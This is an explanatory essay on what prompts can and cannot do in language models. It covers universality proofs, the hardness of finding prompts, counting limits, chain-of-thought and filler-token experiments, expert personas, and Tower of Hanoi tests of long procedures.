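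The assumption of unlimited written steps is harder to drop. A system with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states, so it cannot imitate every Turing machine. Long computations also need a lot of text. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound under which a million steps on a general Turing machine may take some 20 million written steps, times a constant that depends on the program.

### Gemini and the 2,027 rules

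The most obvious objection to this proof is that the weights were set by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided it by using an existing model. They found a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every input, that let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro act as the rule-following part of a universal computer.

Their computer is a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a table of rules. At each step, the system looks up the first two symbols in the table, adds the result to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The string therefore works like a queue.

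A small example shows how such a queue can replace a tape. Let a capital letter mark the position of the head in the string a b C d. There are three rules. If the second letter is a capital, add the first letter to the end as a capital. If the first letter is a capital, add it to the end as a small letter. Otherwise, add the first letter unchanged. Three steps give

a b C d → b C d a → C d a B → d a B c.

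The letters are still in the same circular order, but the mark has moved one place to the left, from c to b.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder, because each rule covers only a symbol and the one after it, so a mark can pass only to the symbol before. The mark has to go nearly all the way round the string, while other marks record where it started. In the full construction, moving the head one cell to the left takes 2n steps on a string of n symbols, and moving it to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400, and each step requires a separate call to Gemini.

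Schuurmans and colleagues started from one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which has 15 states and two symbols. They converted it into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens. The system prompt consisted of several copies of the whole rule table. With the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed, they gave Gemini this prompt followed by each of the 2,027 possible pairs of symbols in turn, and it replied with the right result every time.

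The proof consists of these 2,027 checks. If Gemini applies every rule correctly and always gives the same reply to the same input, a loop that keeps calling it will imitate the universal machine. On each call, the software shows Gemini only the two symbols at the front of the queue, adds the reply to the far end, and moves one symbol along. The queue can be far longer than the context window, so the loop provides the unlimited memory that Gemini lacks. Chatbots use a different loop, in which each new token goes directly after the text that the model has just processed.

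Schuurmans and colleagues argue that their loop is only a natural extension of ordinary decoding, and it is simpler than the external memory and text-processing software in Schuurmans's earlier work. But the loop still matters a great deal, because 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols to the queue instead of one. Without those 16 rules, the queue could never grow and the system would not be universal.

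Their own theorems also show how little we can learn about Gemini from universality. With the same loop, a 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous three using only a table, can also imitate any Turing machine. Gemini's task here is to look up entries in a table in its prompt. This does test reliability, but the power to compute anything comes from the rules and the loop, not from anything that makes Gemini more useful than a 4-gram model.

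### Why universality is not enough

A short program can go through every possible string of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a valid proof of a given theorem, and stop when it finds one. The person who writes it doesn't need to know anything about the theorem. With a single prompt containing this program, a Turing-complete model would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof.

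This prompt seems to fit the popular saying, because it works reliably without containing the answer, and someone who doesn't know the answer can write it. But the program can take far too long to run. If a proof is 1,000 symbols long and there are 50 different symbols, the program may have to check up to 50^1000 candidates of that length, or about 10^1699. A computer that had checked a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. If the statement has no proof, the program never stops.

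*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A problem is expressible if some function in a given class gives all the right answers, computable if some procedure that always finishes gives them, and learnable if a learner can find a good solution from data. A problem can have one property without the others. Cryptographic functions, for instance, are easy to compute, but a learner cannot work out from their outputs how they work.

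Turing completeness describes what a system can compute, but language models are useful because of what they have learned. A 4-gram model with the right loop is also Turing complete, yet it isn't useful for finding proofs. When a language model proves a difficult theorem, it does so without trying 10^1699 strings, because training has made promising steps more likely than hopeless ones and the model has enough time to try some of the promising ones.

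### How hard it is to find a good prompt

A suitable prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu, Liu and colleagues proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September 2026) that the search can be extremely difficult. A hard prompt is made of ordinary tokens, unlike a soft prompt, which is a list of numbers that software feeds directly into the network.

Given a fixed transformer, a set of questions with correct answers, and a limit on prompt length, one problem is to decide whether any prompt within the limit makes the model give the correct answers with high enough probability. This problem has been proved NP-complete, even with just one question. Running the model is an easy way to check a proposed prompt, but no known method finds a working prompt quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding the best prompt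 is at least as hard.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about setting on-off switches so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three switches. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

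This result shows that even when a good prompt exists, skill is not always enough to find it in a reasonable time. But the result is about the worst case, and it uses transformers built to encode puzzles. It doesn't show that finding a good prompt for a commercial chatbot is hard. People often find one within minutes because they understand the task and the model has learned from human writing.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

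Yu and colleagues also proved that short prompts have little effect on a transformer's average loss per token over long answers. Loss measures how low a probability the model gives each correct token, given the correct text so far. If prompts grow more slowly than answers, for example with the square root of the answer's length, then for any given transformer, no such prompt changes the average loss by more than a tiny amount once the answers are long enough. This is because attention takes a weighted average over all the text. Ten tokens of prompt make up half the text after ten tokens of answer, but only about 1 percent after a thousand.

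This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a short prompt can make a big difference by getting the model to start on the right task. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of the correct first token in a 1,000-token answer from 1 percent to 99 percent and has no effect on the other tokens. The whole answer becomes 99 times as likely, yet the average loss per token falls by less than 0.005. The labels "French:" and "English:", which improved GPT-3's translations so much, may have worked this way.

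Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives an answer almost the same probability for any two questions that have the same length and end with the same token. The question is then too small a part of the text to affect the result much.

What counts as "long enough" depends on the model and may be far beyond any real context window. The proof relies on a limit to how many times more attention one token can get than another. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, that limit is e^20, or about 485 million, so a few words can stand out in an enormous text. On the Lag system, for example, Gemini found the right rule every time, even though each copy of the rule table takes more than 12,000 tokens and each question only four.

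In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The first was a short prompt, "Please provide a strict proof step by step". The second gave the model a hint condensed from the problem's solution, about a tenth as long, which kept the main idea but left out key steps. The third gave the model the hints for all 90 problems at once. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

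| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short instruction tended to delay the first mistake but didn't increase the number of correct answers. The totals match exactly for all four models, and again when each model had ten attempts, which is odd because random sampling alone should cause some variation. With all 90 hints, the models did worse than with only the relevant one, because they sometimes used the wrong hint. For example, on a problem about logarithms, one model followed a method for counting arrangements and answered 13. The models still did much better with all 90 hints than with none, so the long prompt had not obscured the question.

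Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. They prove that such prompts can avoid both problems, though only for some transformers. In the experiment, however, the hints helped because they contained the main idea of the solution. Length and content changed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a text of the same length without that idea would have helped.

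### Counting prompts and answers

The simplest limit comes from counting and requires no knowledge of transformers. Suppose there are only 10 symbols and prompts can be up to 3 symbols long. There are then 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 possible prompts, including the empty one, and 10^5 = 100,000 possible answers of 5 symbols. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same question and prompt, so for any given question, prompts can make it produce at most 1,111 of those answers, or 1.1 percent. No prompt can make it produce the other 98,889 or more, however large the model is and however long its developers train it.

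Random sampling doesn't help much. Suppose a prompt succeeds if it produces the desired answer at least half the time. Each prompt can do this for at most two answers, so 1,111 prompts can cover at most 2,222 answers. Yu and colleagues prove the general version the same way, by showing there are more long answers than short prompts can cover.

A realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens and 10^5000 answers of 1,000 tokens. Short prompts can therefore reach only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the popular saying that a language model can do anything with the right prompt is false if "anything" means any string of text.

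The counting argument does not, however, rule out that the few answers a model can reach include every essay, program and proof that anyone would ask for. Nearly all of the 10^5000 possible answers are gibberish, and training makes meaningful text far more likely than the rest. Similarly, a good compression program shrinks almost every file that people actually have, because real files contain patterns, even though no program can shrink every possible file.

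The limit matters for information that a model couldn't have learned or worked out, such as a randomly generated password or this morning's thermometer reading. But given only the statement of a theorem, a short program can find a proof, however long, by trying every string. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out getting that proof from a short prompt, though the time required might.

### How many examples it takes to trust a prompt

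People usually choose a prompt because it works on some examples and then rely on it for others. Ernest Davis's experiment with "Yo be real" showed how badly this can go. Yu and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough to guarantee that the success rate in testing is close to the success rate in general. If they are a random sample of N cases, it is sufficient that

N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)))² / ε²,

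where L is the length of the prompt in tokens, T is the size of the vocabulary, ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two success rates, and δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails.

For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a difference of at most 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the two square roots are about 95.97 and 1.22. Squaring their sum, 97.19, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 945,000 examples, far more than most people who write prompts have.

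This number is much higher than necessary. The formula has to hold for every possible prompt of up to 100 tokens at once, including the one that fits the examples best by luck, and it is loose even for that purpose. A standard calculation brings the number down to about 58,000 by using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the risk for each prompt and then adding up the risks. If someone chooses a prompt before looking at the test examples, the same inequality requires only 185 examples, whatever the length of the prompt. Testing a finished prompt on a few hundred new examples is therefore quite informative, while trying thousands of prompts on the same examples and keeping the best can be misleading.

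Yu and colleagues call their bound tight only in the sense that the required number of examples must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Their lower bound uses a specially built model and a task with 267 examples. With 90 percent probability, some 100-token prompt gets all these examples right but fails on more than 90 percent of cases in general. So 267 examples can be far too few, while 945,000 are always enough. The number needed for a real model and a sensible prompt probably depends more on how people chose the prompt than on either figure.

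### Why the theorems do not conflict

Qiu and colleagues prove that their transformer can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt, but they set no limit on the prompt's length. The counting argument applies to their transformer too. A program that prints a random million-digit number must contain roughly as much information as the number itself, so a prompt that makes the transformer print that number will be long. Yu and colleagues limit the prompt's length relative to the answer's and show that prompts within that limit cannot produce some answers.

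A second apparent conflict concerns long computations. In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, a fixed-length prompt controls a computation that can run for millions of steps. This seems to be the situation in which, according to Yu and colleagues, a short prompt loses its influence. Yu and colleagues reply that Qiu's transformer is a special construction. One of its special features is that it gives all its attention to the best-matching token, however long the text is, so it can read an instruction in the prompt as clearly after a million steps as at the start. In the transformers that Yu and colleagues study, every token gets some attention, and the prompt's share shrinks as the text grows.

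Real language models spread their attention in the second way, but they can concentrate it strongly enough to behave more like the first kind over moderate lengths. Neither set of theorems shows how long a particular model can keep following its instructions, which has to be measured. In the Lag system, one wrong reply among a million would ruin the computation. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has become a popular test of such long runs.

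A proof that a prompt exists for every computable function doesn't include a fast way to find it, so the proof is consistent with prompts being hard to find. For Qiu's transformer, finding the prompt means writing the program, which is mechanical for someone who already knows a procedure for the task. Anyone else has to invent the procedure first.

### Whether the prompt or the model supplied the content

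In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed the adversarial compression ratio to detect whether a model has memorised a text. It divides the length of an output by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. When a prompt succeeds, the ratio also helps to show how much of the result came from the prompt and how much from the model.

If a 5-token prompt makes a model write out a 100-token passage, the ratio is at least 20. The prompt is too short to contain the passage, so most of the passage must have come from the model. If the shortest prompt that works is a 5-token instruction to repeat the text, followed by the text, the ratio is 100/105, or about 0.95, and the model contributes only the ability to copy. Prompts like the "output 57" example are of this second kind.

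The ratio is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) defines for a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Here the language model replaces the programming language, and the prompt replaces the program. The counting argument shows that most strings can't have a high ratio. In the example with ten symbols, there are 11,111 prompts of up to 4 symbols, so at most about 11 percent of all 5-symbol answers can have a ratio above 1. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence that the model contributed part of the answer.

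A long output from a short prompt doesn't show what kind of contribution the model made. A short request for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 produces thousands of tokens, and so does one for a famous speech. The model works out the numbers by following a simple pattern but has to remember the speech. As in the addition tests, a tester can tell the two apart by changing the request, for instance to every seventh number starting from 4,318.

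The ratio is also hard to calculate because it depends on the shortest prompt that works, and finding that prompt can be extremely difficult in the worst case. In practice, a tester finds some short prompt, which gives only a lower bound on the ratio.

For reasoning tasks, the ratio can be misleading. The answers in the mathematics competition are whole numbers below 1,000, much shorter than the questions, so the ratio for the final answer will usually be below 1 even if the model did all the work. Measuring the full written solution instead overstates the model's contribution. The hints that Yu and colleagues used were about a tenth as long as the solutions, so the ratio would be around 10, not counting the question. The model supplied most of the text, but the hints raised the number of problems that Qwen-7B solved from 12 to 42.

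The hint for the logarithm problem shows how much a few words can contribute. Yu and colleagues replaced the logarithms of x, y and z with a, b and c, wrote out the three linear equations that follow, and explained how to solve them, which left only routine algebra. A better test of where the content came from is to remove the hint, see what the model can still do, and then ask who could have written the hint. They wrote theirs by condensing the solutions, so they needed the solutions first.

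## Two common prompt phrases: "think step by step" and "you are an expert"

The hints in the competition experiment worked because they contained part of each solution. "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about the problem, yet in 2022 adding it to the prompt more than quadrupled one model's score on a set of arithmetic questions. The phrase gets a model to write more before it answers, which increases how much it can compute. "You are an expert" mainly changes whose writing the model imitates, and experiments have mostly found that it does little for factual accuracy.

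### The 2022 experiment

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested "think step by step" on 12 sets of questions in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They called the method zero-shot chain of thought because, unlike earlier chain-of-thought prompts, theirs contained no worked examples.

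They prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt was the question followed by "A: Let's think step by step.", and the model continued from there. Software then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to all this text, sent it back to the model, and took the first number in the reply. For comparison, the model also answered the same questions without writing any steps.

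Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of word problems that each take several calculations, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems. Putting eight solved examples in the prompt raised the MultiArith score to only 33.8 percent when the examples gave just the answers, but to 93.0 percent when they showed the steps, so most of the improvement from the examples came from the steps.

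Kojima and colleagues also replaced the phrase with other openings, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning:

| Opening of the model's answer | Accuracy on MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
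| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| No added text | 17.7 |

The word "First," did almost as well as "think step by step", so an explicit request to think isn't necessary. Both seem to work because people who begin an answer this way usually go on to write out a solution. Holtzman and Tan give a similar explanation, that the phrase resembles the text that precedes written reasoning in the training data, and that written reasoning tends to lead to correct answers.

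The phrase did not always help. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. One apparent success came from a bad comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but guessing would get about half the questions right. When the prompt for the final answer was simply "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without the phrase and 52.3 percent with it.

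The same check gave a different result on Coin Flip, a task in which the model must say whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after four people have each either flipped it or left it alone. With the plain ending, the model got 53.8 percent right, close to chance, without the phrase and 87.8 percent with it.

### One pass and eight bits

Coin Flip is a small version of a problem called parity, which is to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The coin is still heads up if the number of flips is even. Parity is easy for anyone who can keep a running tally, as with the string 10110101:

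| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | odd |

A model that writes out the second row needs only the previous word and the next bit at each step, and the last word it writes is the answer.

Without written steps, the model has to compute the answer from the eight bits in one pass through its layers. It processes all the positions in parallel, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The tally at the fifth bit depends on the tally at the fourth, so a higher layer has to compute it. Passing a tally along the string this way would take about one layer per bit.

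A quicker method is to combine the bits in pairs. The first layer turns 10, 11, 01 and 01 into odd, even, odd and odd. The second combines these into odd and even, and the third combines those into odd. Eight bits take three layers, and doubling the string's length adds one more. But a network has a fixed number of layers, so this method will fail on strings beyond some length. Written steps remove this limit because the network takes each new word as input and runs through all its layers again.

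A network could also average the bits, which attention does easily. The average of the eight bits is 0.625, and changing one bit moves it to 0.5 or 0.75. In a string of 1,000 bits, changing one bit moves the average by only 0.001, but the answer still has to flip.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that a transformer cannot compute parity on long strings in a single pass if each attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, uses only the position with the highest score. A small share of the bits can be set so that the heads give them the highest scores, and the output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping a bit that the output doesn't depend on changes the right answer but not the model's. Checking whether a string contains a 0 is much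 easier, because one head can give 0s the highest score and so find one if it is there.

Real language models spread their attention over many positions, and the limit is weaker for them. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that computes parity perfectly in one pass. They set its weights by hand, so the result doesn't show that training would find the same weights.

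Other tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps, are probably out of reach in a single pass, whatever the weights. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. This class includes parity, but it includes tracking the five objects only if two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same.

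Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can do. For an input of n tokens, about log n steps, or roughly ten for a thousand tokens, add very little. With about n steps, a transformer can do any task that a reader with a fixed amount of memory could do in one reading, including parity and tracking the five objects. With about n² steps, it can tell whether a route exists between two towns on a map of one-way roads. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The results on what transformers can do assume ideal weights, a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified design.

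These theorems explain why a model of fixed depth needs written steps for long problems, but they don't explain the result on Coin Flip. A network with dozens of layers could easily track four flips in one pass. Text-davinci-002 scored near chance because it had not learned a reliable way to do this in training. It did much better with written steps because each step was a simple inference of a kind it had learned.

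If written steps help mainly with calculation, they should help less on tasks that need little of it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which covers 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent. In their own tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 percent of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

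Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with carrying it out, and models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and left the rest to a conventional solver program. So the best way to use a model on such a problem may be to put it in a scaffold with a solver, rather than to prompt it for more reasoning.

### Dots in place of steps

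Each token a model writes adds another pass through the model, so meaningless tokens might help as much as reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the reasoning steps with rows of dots.

The experiment used a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of numbers, the model has to say whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A quick way to check is to add up every pair and see whether a third number cancels the result. The four numbers form six pairs, and no pair's sum depends on another's. The model can therefore do the six additions in parallel, one at each of six dots, and look for a match in the next layer.

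Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch, and it reached 100 percent accuracy with dots. Without dots, it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only because the training data also contained solutions with the pair sums written out in a fixed order. When the written solutions were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the model did not learn to use dots. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had received no such training, and they did no better with dots than when they answered immediately.

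Newer models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and told them to reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent. It solved 51 percent when the problem was followed by the numbers 1 to 300, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51 percent. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so researchers had overlooked the ability for more than a year.

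The effect varies between models. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, counting raised Opus 4.5's score from 47 to 59 percent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53 to 32. Repeating the problem raised Gemini's score to 68 percent.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent, but filler before the question didn't help. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number tended to appear in the model's internal state at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, it had often retrieved both numbers but not added them.

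Brauer and colleagues then copied the internal state at the dots from one question into another, leaving the rest of the second question unchanged. On a simpler addition task with 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13 percent of the time, and that answer became much more likely overall. This is good evidence that the model computes something at the dots, though copying the state usually wasn't enough to replace the second question's answer completely.

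But dots cannot fully replace written steps. In the parity example, the word "odd" after the fifth bit carries the tally back to the bottom of the network. A dot in the same place would be the same whatever the tally, so it can't do this. Filler lets the model do more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them, and Pfau and colleagues point out that even a large number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰. In practice, Opus 4.5 solved 51 percent of Greenblatt's competition problems with filler, but about 91 percent when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

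### What the phrase adds now

Since o1, developers have used rewards to train models to write out their steps without being asked. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 then brought this ability to models with public weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3 has a setting that turns it on or off. Researchers who want an immediate answer now have to stop the model from writing out its steps. Brauer and colleagues did this with a newer Kimi model by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section.

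Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much "think step by step" still helps on GSM8K. They compared three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama, a general-purpose model; Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with stronger reasoning; and Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics.

| Model | Question alone (%) | With "Let's think step by step" (%) | Best result with human-written examples (%) |
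|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |

The phrase still helps Llama a lot because Llama sometimes answers before it has done the calculation. One problem mixes 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water with 15 litres of another that is three-fifths water. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", then correctly calculated 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water, but kept reasoning until it returned to 16. Mathstral wrote the steps first and answered 15. It usually does this without being told, so the phrase helps it little.

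Worked examples, which had helped earlier models a lot, lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the style of the examples distracts a model that already has its own way of solving problems. Some apparent failures were only formatting problems. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3 percent when the software looked for the answer after a particular mark, but 86.9 percent when the experimenters asked it to state its final answer separately.

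The table doesn't show what the phrase does for models trained to reason at length, like o1, because none of these three models was trained that way. There is reason to expect an even smaller effect on those models, since they write the steps anyway. In the competition experiment, too, asking for a step-by-step proof made no difference to the scores. Written steps matter as much as they did in 2022, but users no longer need a special phrase to get them.

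### "You are an expert"

The case for expert personas also starts from how language models learn. A base model trains on text by people with varying levels of expertise. Reynolds and McDonell point out that its predictions for an ambiguous prompt cover the ways *any* person might continue it. A good prompt should therefore rule out the continuations the user doesn't want, including those by incompetent authors.

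In a simplified version of this argument, there are only two kinds of author, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = P(expert) × P(correct | expert) + P(other) × P(correct | other).

Suppose experts are right 90 percent of the time and other authors 40 percent. If the prompt makes it 20 percent likely that the author is an expert, the model will be right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50 percent of the time. If mentioning an expert raises that likelihood to 80 percent, the model will be right 80 percent of the time, without having learned anything new.

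Reynolds and McDonell tried this on two sizes of GPT-3 with a prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". Compared with the plain labels "French:" and "English:", this prompt raised the smaller model's score for translation quality from 23.5 to 26.5. It didn't help the larger model, which scored 32.9 with the prompt and 33.3 with the labels.

For several reasons, the method might do less for a modern chatbot than the formula suggests. Post-training already favours correct answers, so the model may be close to its best without a persona. A persona, like any other phrasing, can't supply a fact that the model never learned. And experts rarely begin articles by saying that they are experts, so the phrase may be weak evidence that expert writing will follow.

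The largest of these experiments on factual questions found no benefit. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested open models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They tried 162 personas, including lawyers, software engineers, mothers and strangers, both as the model's own role and as the person it was talking to. No persona led to significantly better results than using none, and some led to worse results. Two Qwen models were insensitive to all 162. Personas that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than others.

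In the same experiment, accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results. This is weaker evidence for personas than it seems, because it is like counting a model as successful if it is right at least once in many attempts. Ten blind guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer about 94 percent of the time. To benefit from personas in practice, a user would have to know in advance which one to choose. Zheng and colleagues tried several automatic ways of choosing, which often did no better than picking at random.

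Personas change what models write. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models various personas and compared their answers with those they gave under 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". The answers varied more between personas than between rewordings, for every model and every set of questions. Some of the questions were about beliefs and values, where a different answer isn't necessarily better or worse.

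*Principled Personas* (2025) reports somewhat more favourable results. Expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. However, adding irrelevant details to a persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even for the largest models. An expert persona may therefore bring a small improvement, but only testing can show whether it does. The evidence on factual accuracy doesn't count against using a persona to set an answer's tone or specify its audience.

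### A research paper from the future

If mentioning an expert could make a model more accurate, someone might try a prompt that implies an expert author who knows something nobody knows today. For example, they might give a base model the name of a medical journal, the date March 2046 and the title "A drug that halts Alzheimer's disease: results from 4,000 patients", and let it write the rest.

The case that this could work rests mainly on a premise from Reynolds and McDonell, that what people write depends on the world they write about. Predicting a conversation between theoretical physicists therefore requires some knowledge of physics. Similarly, reliably predicting the next words of a genuine paper about a successful drug requires knowing which drug it was. A good enough predictor that treated the page as genuine would have to name a drug that works. If so, the right prompt could in principle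 produce any discovery that people will ever publish.

This argument has substance, because the same reasoning explains why predicting text can require a network to multiply. But the answer to a multiplication problem follows from the numbers in it, whereas whether a drug works depends on facts about the human body that may not follow from anything in the training data. The argument is therefore stronger for mathematics, where a proof follows from axioms that the model has already learned.

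The usual reply is that a language model predicts what a page dated 2046 would plausibly contain, given its training. Every such page in the training data was written before training ended. These pages are novels, forecasts, jokes and typing errors, and none reports a real discovery from 2046. The better a model predicts text, the more confidently it will continue the page as fiction. A weaker model might treat the page as genuine, but it would also be less able to work out what the paper would contain.

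Even a model that treated the page as genuine could predict well without knowing the answer. Suppose everything known today leaves 1,000 drugs equally likely to be the one that works. The best possible prediction then gives each a probability of 0.1 percent. The software picks one at random, and the model then describes its success in convincing detail. The prediction was sound, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that the drug named is the wrong one. Running the prompt many times would produce a long list of candidates that somebody would still have to test.

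The format of a research paper causes a further problem. A paper usually states its result in the abstract at the start and leaves out most of the failed attempts that led to it. A model that imitates this format has to state the result before doing the work, just as Llama had to defend "16 liters" after writing it too early. This matters even for theorems, where the model might find the answer if it first wrote out enough steps. Prompting it to explore the problem should therefore be more useful than telling it that the problem is already solved.

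One possible answer to the objection about dates is to label every page of training data with its true date. A model might then learn how research changes from year to year and extrapolate, and it would be less likely to treat a future date as a sign of fiction. But the labels would not provide the missing facts about drugs or the results of the calculations that come before an abstract. The original argument is also about an ideal predictor, and a real network's design and training both limit how close it comes to one.

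One way to test the idea is to take a model whose training data end in 2024 and have it write abstracts for papers published in 2026, given only titles that don't reveal the results. The tester can then compare the findings in those abstracts with the real ones, and with the guesses of specialists who know only what was known in 2024. Matching the real findings more often than the specialists did would be evidence that the model can supply new content, but writing abstracts that merely read like real ones would not.

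## The Tower of Hanoi: following a given procedure for many steps

The proofs about universal computation assume that a model follows its instructions without error. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient way to measure how long a real model can do this. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg.

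To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others onto the middle peg, and then move them all again, back on top of it. Adding a disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Each move is easy to find. With an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg to the right on every other turn, or from the third peg back to the first. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A person can learn this rule in a minute, but applying it a thousand times without a mistake is much harder.

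### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by Apple in June 2025, used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then checked the moves. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the answer wrong.

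Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. The first mistake usually came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight disks and after about 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

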